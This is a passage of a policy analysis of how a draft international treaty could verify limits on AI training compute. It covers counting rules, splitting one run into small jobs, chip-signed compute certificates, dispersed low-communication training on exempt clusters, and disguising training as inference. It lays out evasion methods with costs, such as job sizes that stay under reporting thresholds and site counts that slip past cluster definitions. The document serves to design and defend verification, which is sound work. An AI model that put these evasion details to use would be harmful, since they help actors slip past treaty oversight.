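| Abandoned pre-training run | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Final pre-training run | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Repeated operations to save memory | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Private synthetic data, one sample in ten kept | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Reward model (scores outputs during reinforcement learning) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
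| Safety evaluations | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | **157** | **79** | **104** | **157** |
| **Verdict** | | compliant | over the limit | over the limit |

The same project passes under California's wording and fails under the other two. If the Commission counted only the synthetic samples that the developer kept, the total would be 81.5 and the project would pass under its rules too.

The result also depends on measurement error. The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, its error is no more than 30 percent of the reported figure. A developer who reported 80 for this project would be under the limit and exactly at the edge of that margin, since 80 plus 30 percent is 104. Deliberately choosing the low figure would violate the best-judgement condition, but an outsider would struggle to prove that the choice was deliberate. A treaty that allowed a margin would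 need to apply it cautiously, for example by requiring the estimate plus 30 percent to stay below the limit.

California's law says that the compute "includes" the listed items, so a regulator could argue for a wider reading than the one in the table. A treaty partner would be in a weaker position to argue this, because a state that benefits from a narrow reading has little reason to give it up, as the dispute over the SS-19 showed.

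### Open resources between states

The project would also be under the limit in the Commission's rules if the developer published its synthetic data, because the 25 units for that data would no longer count and the total would fall from 104 to 79.

The Commission has a good reason for this exception. Public synthetic data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data, and a small company that downloads a collection of text can't know how much computation went into producing it. In a market, few companies would publish valuable data to reduce paperwork, because competitors could use it too.

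That restraint is weaker for a state. A government could pay one institute to generate and publish the data, and every project in the country could then use it without adding to its own compute total. Rivals would get the data too, but that may not matter much to a government that has the chips to use it when most others don't. Publication would be worse for the treaty, whose members want to stop anyone from building the forbidden model, because it would help everyone get closer. A state could also have a friendly country outside the treaty generate the data, then download it.

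Open weights make the choice of rule matter even more, because many of the older models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP are free to download. If a rule counted their original compute, anyone who adapted one slightly would break the treaty. If it counted that compute as zero, a project could start from a model that had already exceeded the limit and still have its full allowance left. The draft treaty compromises by limiting further training of older models to 10^23 FLOP.

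A treaty could use a similar cut-off date for data. Data already public when the treaty came into force would add nothing to a developer's total. Later synthetic data would add the computation used to generate it, whether or not someone had published it, and data of unknown origin would add a standard estimate. This would overstate the totals of honest developers who use ordinary web text, since nobody can reliably tell which of it a model wrote. A workable version would probably need an allowance for such text, and the parties would have to negotiate its size.

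### Is full accounting practical?

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommended counting only the large pre-training run. They accepted that fine-tuning can make a model much more capable, but thought it impractical to measure again after every round. Under their rule, the project in the ledger would total 70.

A year later Heim worked on a study for the European Commission, also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, that made a different recommendation. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the weights of a released model, with specific exclusions. They observed that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened because developers were getting more from synthetic data, reasoning at the time of use and frequent updates. A rule that counts only pre-training misses more of the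 work as developers shift effort to these other methods.

The burden of fuller accounting also depends on how close a project is to the limit. The Forum suggests starting with a rough method and switching to a precise one only if the result makes it necessary. A hospital system that trains a model with 10^21 FLOP could overstate its total tenfold and still be below the draft treaty's reporting threshold. Only developers near a limit would need a detailed ledger, and they have large budgets and already keep records of what their chips do.

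The harder part of the objection is how to attribute computation that benefits several models. If one set of synthetic data is used to train five models, counting all the computation that generated it toward each model gives a total across the five that exceeds the computation performed. That is acceptable for a limit on each model, because each benefited from all the data. It would cause errors in the compute accounting that Baker and colleagues describe, where the jobs have to add up to a data centre's capacity. A treaty would therefore need separate records of the computation that counts toward each model's limit and the computation each chip performed.

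Counting rules also go out of date. Erben and colleagues wrote that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. Among developers of reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared details of its methods, so they had to rely on informal conversations with employees. The Commission can revise its list of exclusions alone. If treaty members could change theirs only by unanimous agreement, a state that had found a useful exclusion could block its removal.

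## Can one long training run be cut into jobs that each pass?

Every counting rule depends on knowing where a model's training began. A developer can obscure that through sequential splitting, which cuts one long run into several jobs. Each job loads the checkpoint that the previous job saved, trains the model further and stops before it reaches the limit. Splitting adds almost no overhead because developers already save checkpoints to recover from crashes, and the final model is practically the same as one from an unbroken run.

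Suppose a state wants to train a model with 4×10^24 FLOP, four times the draft treaty's limit, and divides the training into five equal jobs.

| Job | FLOP in this job | Verdict on the job alone | FLOP since training began | Verdict on the running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8×10^23 | compliant | 8×10^23 | compliant |
| 2 | 8×10^23 | compliant | 1.6×10^24 | over the limit |
| 3 | 8×10^23 | compliant | 2.4×10^24 | over the limit |
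| 4 | 8×10^23 | compliant | 3.2×10^24 | over the limit |
| 5 | 8×10^23 | compliant | 4×10^24 | over the limit |

All five jobs pass a test that checks each job separately. But the second job fails a test that adds up compute along the model's lineage (the chain of earlier models and checkpoints it descends from). At that point, the state still has most of the work to do.

Jobs this size would need approval under the draft treaty, and inspectors who read the training code would see it load a checkpoint. To avoid both, a state could cut the run into smaller jobs. At 9×10^21 FLOP per job, just below the reporting threshold, training the same model takes 445 jobs. A cluster of 1,000 H100s, running at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, would finish each job in about two and a half hours and all of them in about 47 days.

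### Adding up a customer's jobs

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to catch splitting from the records that cloud providers keep about the jobs they host. They sort compute structuring into three classes:

- **Sequential workloads:** each job continues from the last one's weights, perhaps under another account or with another provider.
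- **Disaggregated workloads:** several accounts train at the same time and exchange updates.
- **Masking:** a customer makes training look like something else, such as inference or a weather simulation.

They consider sequential splitting the most straightforward and affordable of these, because only the logistics change.

Their scheme first classifies each job separately. The provider compares the job's total compute, rate of compute and bandwidth between servers with a threshold for each. It labels the job "training" if the customer declares it as training or all three measurements exceed their thresholds, "potentially training" if only one or two do, and "non-training" if none do. Seferis and Fist argue that customers can't defeat this classification by masking, because they can add fake activity to a job but can't remove the compute, speed and data traffic that training needs.

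The provider then adds up the compute of all the customer's possible training jobs that run one after another. It does the same for parallel jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data, and for combinations of the two. If a total or a combined rate is too high, the customer faces an inspection. For consecutive jobs, the provider doesn't check whether one job's weights went into the next, so the total also includes unrelated jobs.

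Seferis and Fist suggest sorting jobs with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, a hundred times below the 10^26 limit in Executive Order 14110. A threshold at the legal limit would miss every piece of a split run, because each piece is below it. With the lower threshold, a developer would have to cut a run of 10^26 FLOP into more than 100 pieces to stay under it, and the provider would still flag any piece that exceeded a separate threshold for computing rate. The rate threshold doesn't need to be lowered to catch split runs, because cutting a run into consecutive pieces doesn't slow it down. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that a developer who stayed under it would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model.

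They concede that the provider would have no reason to add the jobs together if a developer could train parts of a model in parallel, with almost no communication between them, and combine the parts at the end.

Seferis and Fist argue for the scheme but ran no experiment to test it. They note that public datasets of cloud jobs don't represent frontier training, so nobody knows how many ordinary jobs the thresholds would catch. The number would probably be large at the draft treaty's scale. A run of 10^24 FLOP spread over three years uses only about 11 H100s, so the rate threshold would flag almost every larger job, including inference. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because few companies can pay for frontier training, but far more organisations can rent a dozen chips.

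### When the customer is a state

The scheme makes four assumptions that suit a company renting chips: fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, they report honestly to a central body, they know who their customers are, and developers want a new model within about 18 months.

A government can train in its own data centres without renting anything. It may also have access to chips that outsiders can't trace. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites work by the research group Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China, and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners.

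State-owned providers can't be relied on to report honestly, and Petrie and Aarne doubt that rival states would all trust any one intermediary with a close view of their AI programmes.

Even perfect identity checks would miss the split if a ministry had five real companies run one job each. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, anticipated that a government might force several firms to work together, and suggested treating all chip owners as one. That suits Shavit's method, which looks for traces of a large run on randomly chosen chips, but it wouldn't work for a method that adds up jobs by customer, because all the country's jobs would count toward one total. A thousand H100s perform 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, so any country with a modest AI industry would exceed the limit within two weeks, even if all its training jobs were small and unrelated.

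Seferis and Fist consider a delay of three years or more "effectively safe" because the state of the art will have advanced by then. The draft treaty would freeze the state of the art, potentially for decades, so a government that spent four years training a forbidden model would still be ahead of everyone who had kept to the limit.

### When the chips do the counting

A verifier dealing with states therefore needs a compute total for each model instead of each customer. Chips could provide one, but only if they track compute across jobs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a 2025 paper, describes chips that issue signed measurements of the compute in a training run. If each measurement covers only one job, all five jobs in the example pass. For the second job to fail, the chips must also count the compute that went into the weights it started from.

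The counters in Petrie and Aarne's design reset to zero at the start of each session, so a signed certificate containing the FLOP log has to accompany the checkpoint as a record of earlier work. A later job that loads both the weights and the certificate can continue the count. The second job would then start at 8×10^23 FLOP and have only 2×10^23 left.

The log also prevents double counting. Suppose a job of 6×10^23 FLOP produces a checkpoint, and two later jobs each train a copy of it for another 1.5×10^23 FLOP before the developer combines the results. Adding the totals of the two copies counts the original job twice and gives 1.5×10^24 FLOP, which is over the limit. The log lists the original job once, so adding its entries gives the correct total of 9×10^23 FLOP.

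A state that wanted to cheat would omit the certificate and present the checkpoint as a fresh start. To prevent this, Shavit proposed that every run take its starting weights from a known pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short number, called a seed, into a long series of random-looking numbers. The verifier can rerun the generator with the same seed and check that the weights match. There is no realistic chance of finding a short seed that produces a trained model. Chips could then accept weights that match a seed and start their count at zero, or accept weights with a valid certificate and continue from the count it records.

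Petrie and Aarne's waiting period for unexplained data would also slow down splitting. The chips would accept the data only if an auditor or a public ledger confirmed that its digital fingerprint was at least, for example, three months old. Petrie and Aarne calculate that under a limit of 10^26, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 by restarting from checkpoints. The five-job project has four restarts, so the waiting would add a year. That delay could be ruinous for a company in a race, but a government could use the chips for other projects while it waited and lose only time.

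### Training records that a verifier can check

Since guarantee processors don't exist yet, researchers have also worked on records that a verifier can check by rerunning parts of the training.

In Shavit's proposal, software built into the chips copies the weights in memory at random moments and stores a fingerprint of each copy. The developer keeps a transcript of the run that includes the settings, the training data in order and the checkpoints. Inspectors collect fingerprints from randomly chosen chips, ask for the transcript that explains each one and rerun short stretches of the training on a cluster that both sides trust. Developers would need transcripts even for small jobs, because a fragment of a model's weights doesn't show how long the model had been training.

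Lower limits make this take more inspections. Shavit's formula gives about 764,000 chip inspections a year for a 90 percent chance of catching a run that reaches twice a 10^24 limit in a world with ten million H100s. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year, that would require more than 750 inspectors, while the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also call the trusted computing facility "a tall order".

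A state might forge the transcript. Shavit reports that researchers have already fooled an earlier protocol built on the same idea. A state would find this easier than they did, because it knows the real history of the run and might be willing to use more compute on the forgery than on the training. As a partial defence, Shavit suggests that developers log a fingerprint of the data and settings before a run begins, when they can't yet know what weights it will produce. It isn't clear how to do this for reinforcement learning, where much of the training data is generated during the run.

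*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a working system of this general kind, built to check claims in machine-learning research. At every update, the software signs fingerprints of the training data and of the weights before and after. Each entry must start with the weights that ended the previous one, and the software reruns a random 1 percent of updates to check them. On a model with 2 billion weights, the system increased training time by at most 19 percent and memory use by at most 11 percent. In tests on altered training data, it caught nearly every change large enough to matter.

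The models in these tests are very small by frontier standards. The system also assumes that a trainer can't reverse-engineer or imitate an obscured program running on its own machines, which is a strong assumption if the trainer is an intelligence service. Ansari sees a substantial but narrowing gap between the protections now sold to cloud customers and those that could withstand a state that physically holds the chips.

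The verifier in Liu and Sharma's system also cannot detect sequential splitting from a single record. The verifier needs the model's complete starting state, and the record covers only what happened afterwards. The government in the example could hand over five honest records, each beginning with a checkpoint. To discover the split, the verifier would have to check that the starting weights in each record matched either a seed or the final weights in another record.

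Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that a run followed its declared steps without revealing them. The 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that this is much harder for training than for inference, because training is long, often involves randomness and is orders of magnitude more complex. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. Their own largest model has 200 times as many.

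### Weights with no history

Certificates and training records can't account for weights that come from outside the system, and some chips will never issue certificates. Shavit pointed out in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use, many without the necessary security features. The draft treaty also exempts clusters below 16 H100-equivalents, and countries that haven't joined may not install the hardware.

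If the verifier counts weights from these sources as having used zero FLOP, a state can do part of its training there and keep its full allowance. An exempt cluster just under the threshold could contribute about 5×10^23 FLOP in a year, half the treaty's limit. If the verifier refuses such weights, nobody can build on a model made elsewhere, even a harmless one. The verifier could also estimate the FLOP from the model's size, but a state could benefit whenever the estimate was too low.

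Refusing weights also requires recognising them. A checkpoint passed off as ordinary data would be hard to detect from the amount of data coming in. A model with 3.8 billion weights takes up about 7.6 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. Its training text might run to 3.3 trillion tokens, or about 13 terabytes at four bytes each, so the weights would be less than a thousandth of the total. To catch them, any allowance for unexplained data would have to be much smaller than a checkpoint.

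Models that predate the treaty have no certificates either. Under the draft's 10^23 limit on further training, a state could start from DeepSeek-V3 and legally reach a total of about 3.1×10^24, more than three times the limit for a new model. If inspectors applied the 10^23 limit to each job separately, the state could add 10^24 by splitting further training into ten jobs.

One remedy would be a register of old models. When the treaty took effect, each state would submit a fingerprint of every large model it held, without handing over the weights. Anyone could submit fingerprints of public models. The chips would accept an old model only if it matched a fingerprint in the register, and the certificate from each later round would record how much of the 10^23 the developer had used. This would stop a state from secretly training a model after the treaty began and claiming it was older. But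 a state could still train a registered model further on chips outside the system and run the result there, where no covered chip would check it.

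## Can training be spread over clusters too small to be covered?

The five jobs in the last example ran one after another. A state could also run the parts of a job at the same time on many small clusters in different places, each below the draft treaty's registration threshold of 16 H100-equivalents.

Slow connections used to rule out spreading training over small clusters. Developers usually train large models by data parallelism, giving each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the data. After every step, the groups exchange corrections, one number for every weight in the model, and average them to keep the copies identical. Data centres handle this with links of 400 gigabits a second or more. Over home-speed connections, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion weights) this way would take 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized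 training over the internet scale*.

Low-communication training, in which separate sites exchange updates rarely and in compressed form, removes most of that traffic. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Each site trains its own copy of the model, called a replica, for a set number of steps without contacting the others.
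2. The site compares its new weights with the ones it started from. The difference is its update.
3. The sites compress their updates, exchange them and take the average.
4. Every site applies the average, so that all the replicas match again, and the next round begins.

A site that trains for 100 steps between exchanges sends a hundredth as much traffic as one that exchanges after every step, before any compression. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, put the usual reduction at up to a factor of 500. However, the replicas diverge during each round, and if two of them have improved in different directions, their average may be worse than either.

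Much of the later research tries to reduce that penalty or the time lost to waiting. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) sends the update in pieces while training continues. Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) lets sites work at their own pace, so a run can survive the loss of some sites and use several types of chip. Factored Gossip DiLoCo (2026) requires the replicas only to stay close after each exchange, not to match exactly. In SPICE (2026), each site sends fewer numbers to more partners, which limits the loss of quality as the number of replicas grows.

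### The largest runs so far

As of spring 2026, the largest published DiLoCo-style training run was *Covenant-72B* (2026). Volunteers, who could join and leave freely, used ordinary internet connections to train a model with 72.7 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The run took 4.8×10^23 FLOP, nearly half of what the draft treaty would allow. The participants compressed their updates more than 146-fold, and the model performed about as well as centrally trained models of similar scale. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, notes that the participants' chips spent 94.5 percent of the time computing and the rest waiting for data.

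Covenant-72B shows that the internet is fast enough for distributed training, but it doesn't show that exempt clusters could do the work. Each participant needed a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, or about 18 H100-equivalents, so the draft treaty would have required every participant to register.

A newer run, described in Cruz's *Orion-100B*, used much smaller sites. The company Macrocosmos split a model with 100 billion weights into 16 stages and put each stage on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip. The chips passed intermediate results from one stage to the next, a technique called pipeline parallelism, so no site held the whole model. The run used three copies of the pipeline, with 48 chips in five American data centres, and reached about 65 percent of the speed of chips placed side by side. Macrocosmos stopped it after two days to save money, when it had used about 7×10^20 FLOP,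 roughly a seven-hundredth of Covenant-72B's total. The run was a test of the machinery, and two days of training give little evidence of how good a finished model would be.

Kryś and colleagues distinguish decentralised training, in which a community contributes chips and nobody is in charge, from distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates many sites. Covenant-72B is close to the first kind. A government evading a treaty would use distributed training, which is easier because the government can choose its own hardware and trust its own sites. Kryś and colleagues, like Rahman, consider post-training better suited to slow connections than pre-training.

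### What it would cost to pass each limit

Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built a simulator to estimate what it would cost to break MIRI's draft treaty this way. In the main scenario, every site has at most 16 H100-equivalents and a 100-megabit-per-second connection, about what a household might have. The developer has 740 days.

The time limit comes from a formula for the longest run worth starting. When chips, methods and budgets are all improving, a run that lasts too long loses to one that starts later with better tools. The formula is

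T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where T is the time in years and the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At today's rates T is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that under the treaty these quantities would grow by 6, 50 and 3 percent a year. As continuous rates those are 0.058, 0.405 and 0.030, which add up to 0.493 and give a T of about two years. By slowing progress, then, the treaty would give an evader about five times as long to work.

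The simulator then makes two deductions from the raw number of operations:

C_local = C_throughput × η

C_quality = C_local × χ

C_throughput is the number of operations the chips perform for training. Multiplying it by the efficiency factor η gives local-equivalent compute, the amount that would have done the same work in a single data centre. Multiplying that by χ gives quality-adjusted compute, the amount a well-planned central run would have needed to produce an equally good model.

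η combines up to four losses. Infrequent exchanges waste 2 to 10 percent of the compute in the runs Rahman models, and compressing the updates wastes about 1 percent. Combining many replicas usually causes the largest loss, and can leave anywhere from 15 to 90 percent of the compute. If the developer splits the model between sites, as Macrocosmos did, compressing the intermediate results adds a fourth loss.

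The factor χ reflects limited memory. Any amount of compute has a best balance between model size and training data. A site has to hold the whole model, or its share of one, in memory, so an evader with plenty of compute ends up training too small a model on too much data.

| Target | Sites | η | χ | Quality-adjusted FLOP | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.3×10^24 | $1.6 million |
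| DeepSeek-V3 (3.3×10^24) | 7 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 3.3×10^24 | $6.3 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 6.4×10^24 | $31 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B (3.8×10^25) | 625 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 1.2×10^25 | $441 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 2.1×10^25 | $3.8 billion |

The targets refer to local-equivalent compute. In the last row, the chips perform about 2.5×10^26 operations. Multiplying by 0.39 gives 10^26, and multiplying that by 0.21 gives 2.1×10^25. The developer therefore performs about twelve operations for each one that a central run would have needed.

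Passing the draft treaty's limit costs almost nothing extra. Two sites with 16 H100s each, running in an 8-bit format that doubles their speed, get there within the two years and lose only about a fifth of their work. The higher limits are a different matter. The developer who spends $31 million to pass 10^25 gets a model worth 6.4×10^24, which is less than the limit. The first row worth more than 10^25 costs $441 million, and none is worth 10^26. (Rahman looked for the cheapest way to reach each level of local-equivalent compute, so a developer who cared only about quality might do somewhat better.)

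Rahman considers χ too harsh because developers deliberately overtrain small models, which are cheaper to run. That seems right for modest overtraining, but the model in the last row is overtrained 51-fold. Rahman concludes that distributed training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models". But by the simulator's figures, $3.8 billion buys about as much useful compute as went into GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

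### How far the estimates stretch the evidence

Rahman fitted the main loss factors to experiments with models of at most 16 billion weights and at most 16 replicas. The simulator extends them to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times more replicas. Rahman reports that Covenant-72B confirmed the simulator's predictions at 72 billion weights and performed better than the simulator assumed in some respects.

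The evidence that such training works is therefore strongest for the kind of run that the draft treaty is least able to prevent. The two-site run needs a model of 91 billion weights, not much larger than Covenant-72B, and far fewer replicas than the experiments used. The run with 4,706 sites is far from anything anyone has tried. It also depends on splitting the model between sites, and Rahman finds that cautious assumptions about the loss from splitting would cut the quality-adjusted compute at 2,000 sites by about half.

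Rahman lists three assumptions that favour the evader. The first is that the evader has tens of trillions of tokens of good, unrepeated text, more than anyone has collected from the open web. The second is that the evader is willing to train for two years while the chance of discovery rises, although a six-month run would still exceed the limits. The third is that every site finishes its work on time.

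The third matters because broken hardware needs people to fix it. When Meta trained Llama 3.1, it had about one hardware failure for every 50,000 hours of chip time. At that rate, the two-site project would have about 11 failures in two years. The project with 4,706 sites would have about 36 a day, and each could be at a different site.

### The gap in the draft's definition

The draft treaty covers any set of AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as one set if they are in one place, if the links between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits a second, or if their owner networks them to perform workloads together. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the drafters chose 25 gigabits because hardly any home or office connection is that fast, so ordinary people would not break the rule by accident,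 and because they believed that training over slower links was impractical.

The third condition already forbade dispersed training, because two 16-chip sites that train one model together form a single cluster of 32 chips, however slow the connection. But violations would be hard to detect. An inspector who found one site would see a lawful number of chips, and the owner could deny that the site was part of a larger cluster. Dispersed training therefore falls between restructuring and plain concealment, since each site is lawful by itself and the connection that makes them unlawful together is hard to see.

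Rahman also found that the definition counted computing speed but ignored memory, which determines how large a model a site can hold. Fifty A100 chips have a combined speed of 15.8 H100-equivalents, just under the limit, but they have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1,280 for sixteen H100s. An evader could buy older chips, stay exempt and train a much larger model at each site.

In April 2026 MIRI amended the definition to also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory. Rahman estimates that this cuts the largest model an exempt site can train from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. An evader would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. MIRI announced that the change nearly doubles the cost of evasion, while Rahman's fuller paper estimates an increase of about 50 percent for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. The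 burden on others is small because research workstations and standard eight-chip H100 servers are well below the memory threshold.

The amendment does not, however, block the cheapest way around the draft's own ban. The sites in the first row of the table each hold 16 H100s, with exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so they remain exempt, as do the sites in the last row. The sites in the three rows between hold more memory, so their owners would now have to register them. MIRI describes the loophole as closed, but Rahman's paper more cautiously says that the memory limit makes evasion expensive and complicated, not impossible.

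New methods may also weaken the limit. It works partly by forcing an evader to split large models between sites, and Rahman's simulator applies a large penalty for that. Cruz reports that Macrocosmos compressed its intermediate results 64-fold without loss. If that holds up over a full training run, much of the penalty disappears. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) takes another approach to the memory problem, with a method that trained a sparse model with 2 billion weights over the internet on 16 separate chips with 48 gigabytes each, and matched central training. That model is tiny, but a rule based on memory per site will need regular revision.

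### What could expose a dispersed run

Rahman rates six countermeasures and recommends the last four in this table.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capping internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
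| Memory limit on exempt clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

No measure rates better than "medium" against a state.

Slower connections make dispersed training more expensive. In the simulator, reaching 10^25 FLOP costs $31 million at 100 megabits a second, $119 million at 30 and $2.8 billion at 10. But upload speeds average 57 megabits a second in the United States and 47 in China, so an effective cap would have to cut ordinary households' upload speeds to a fraction of what they are now. A government could also exempt its own sites from the cap.

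Monitoring network traffic is no more promising. A site needs less than 40 megabits a second, and because most internet traffic is encrypted, an observer can see only how much data moves and where. Sites can also exchange data infrequently. They did so every 38 minutes when volunteers across continents trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model. Kryś and colleagues think investigators might still spot a split run from data volumes and network addresses, but only if cloud providers shared information. Ansari says that software for recognising training from its power and network patterns becomes less accurate when a developer spreads the work across providers.

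A chip registry has a better basis, because dispersal hides the cluster but still needs the chips, and more of them than a central run. Rahman estimates that, at 100 megabits a second, a dispersed run of 10^25 FLOP costs about three times as much as a central one. The registry would have to be nearly complete, though, because the 34 sites in that run hold only 544 chips, and the two sites that pass the draft treaty's limit hold only 32. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million AI chips worldwide have no known owner.

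Satellite images wouldn't reveal those chips either. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a classifier for satellite images that found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but missed all four below that. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive cooling equipment, and an exempt site is a sixth of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten are more hopeful about tracking chips that haven't been made yet. Only a few companies make advanced chips and their memory, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory, and lowering the compute limit barely makes this harder.

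Future chips could also report where they are. A server at a known location would send the chip a challenge, and the reply time would limit how far away the chip could be. A verifier could then see many small groups of chips and decide which to visit, but couldn't tell from location alone which groups were working together. Another proposal, the "fixed set", would let chips communicate at high speed only within an approved group. Rahman expects this to block dispersed training, but DiLoCo and its successors are designed to work over slow connections, so the mechanism would have to restrict those too. Neither proposal works on most chips already in use, and since a run can mix types of chip, an evader could add old ones to new ones.

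Whistleblowers become more likely as a network grows, since every site needs buyers, installers and technicians. Rahman suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. MIRI argues that an illicit network would have tens of thousands of sites and could not keep all its staff quiet. This may be true of an attempt at 10^26 FLOP under the amended definition, but not of two sites, which a small, carefully chosen team could run. An informant inside a state programme also risks much more than an employee of an American company, and a foreign reward scheme may never reach them.

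Short-notice inspections have a precedent in nuclear arms control. According to Rahman, the United States and Russia carried out 18 a year from 2011 to 2022. Software or records found at one site might reveal the rest of the network. But some new training methods can continue when sites drop out, so inspectors would need to visit several suspected sites at the same time.

A treaty could also require guarantee processors on exempt chips, once such processors exist. An update that arrived without a signed log would count as unexplained data, and the chip might have to hold it for three months. A run whose sites had to exchange updates every hour or so could not work under that requirement. The requirement would work only if the allowance for unexplained data were too small to fit a compressed update, and it would not affect older chips.

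### Does this end compute governance?

Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay from autumn 2024, argues that compute thresholds won't last. If a rule checks only customers above a certain size, developers can avoid it by splitting a run until each facility is below the threshold. The essay expects methods of dispersed training to improve because large companies, start-ups, universities and Chinese laboratories would all benefit from them. It argues that trying to control this work would produce something like the War on Drugs, with development moving out of sight.

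The essay's open questions included whether such training would work across data centres with different owners or on mixed hardware. Such training now works in both cases. Covenant-72B relied on independent volunteers, and later versions of DiLoCo can combine different chips.

Kryś and colleagues reply that these methods change how developers can use compute but don't reduce how much they need. The leading companies can adopt any improvement themselves and will still have far more chips, so export controls keep their value. This is a good answer to the claim that compute no longer matters. It is a weaker defence of the draft treaty, because 32 chips are enough to exceed the treaty's limit and no export control will reliably keep that many from a government.

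The draft is protected at that scale because a state would gain so little by evading it. Under the original definition, seven exempt sites and $6.3 million would produce a model trained with about as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can already download. The amended definition covers those seven sites because of their memory, so a state would have to spend more for the same result. To get well beyond pre-treaty models by adding compute, a state would need hundreds of sites and hundreds of millions of dollars, and registries, informants and inspections could detect an effort that large. This protection would weaken as training methods improved. If they improved by 50 percent a year, as Rahman assumes they would even under the treaty, then after four years each exempt site would do the work of about five at the start.

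## Can training be disguised as inference?

A state wouldn't need hundreds of small sites if it could hide a training run inside its own registered data centres. Those centres lawfully run inference all day, and the draft treaty doesn't limit how much inference they run on existing models. If a chip's monitor misclassified the hidden training as inference, the chip would sign a "compliant" verdict even though no one had tampered with it. The state's chances therefore depend on workload classification, which infers what kind of job a chip is running from physical or technical signals.

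### What separates the two

Inference needs only a forward pass, in which the chip runs text through the model's weights to produce predictions. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the error so that the software can adjust it. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a token takes about three times as much as running the model on it. In the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, the forward pass accounts for two of the six operations and the backward pass for four.

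Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that no disguise can remove the backward pass from training. An evader can shift energy use from one moment to another or train less, but can't update the weights without it.

The threefold ratio is less useful to a verifier than it sounds, because a power meter measures energy per second, not energy per token, and because the comparison depends on the kind of inference. A model reads a prompt all at once but writes its answer one token at a time. According to *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking inference, reading is often three to five times faster than writing, although the mathematical operations are the same. If training keeps a chip as busy as reading does, training on a token takes no longer than writing one. Training differs from writing mainly in drawing more power, and from reading in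 using more energy per token. A verifier can calculate energy per token only if it knows how many tokens the chip processed.

Rahman and Tajdari measured how far training and non-training work overlap. They ran 286 set-ups of non-training work on an H100 and recorded the operations per byte fetched from memory. In 101 of them, or 35 percent, the figure fell within the range typical of training. A fixed threshold on this measure would therefore raise many false alarms.

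Training also moves more data between chips. In data parallelism, chips constantly exchange corrections, whereas an inference service sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to prevent training instead of detecting it. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other, but their connection to everything else would be so slow that only text could get through. That would block a run that needs thousands of chips. But at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 128 H100s alone would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three months.

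### Five rounds of disguise

To test whether a detector could do better than a fixed threshold, Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine signals once a second: how busy the processor and memory were, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data going to and from the host computer. Nvidia chips already report these signals, and reading them doesn't slow the work or reveal code, data or weights.

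The dataset has 1,404 recordings from nine chip models, ranging from a laptop's graphics chip to the B200. Of these recordings, 867 were of training runs, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Of the training runs, 421 used software designed to make them look like something else. The recordings took about 117 hours of chip time, or five minutes per run on average.

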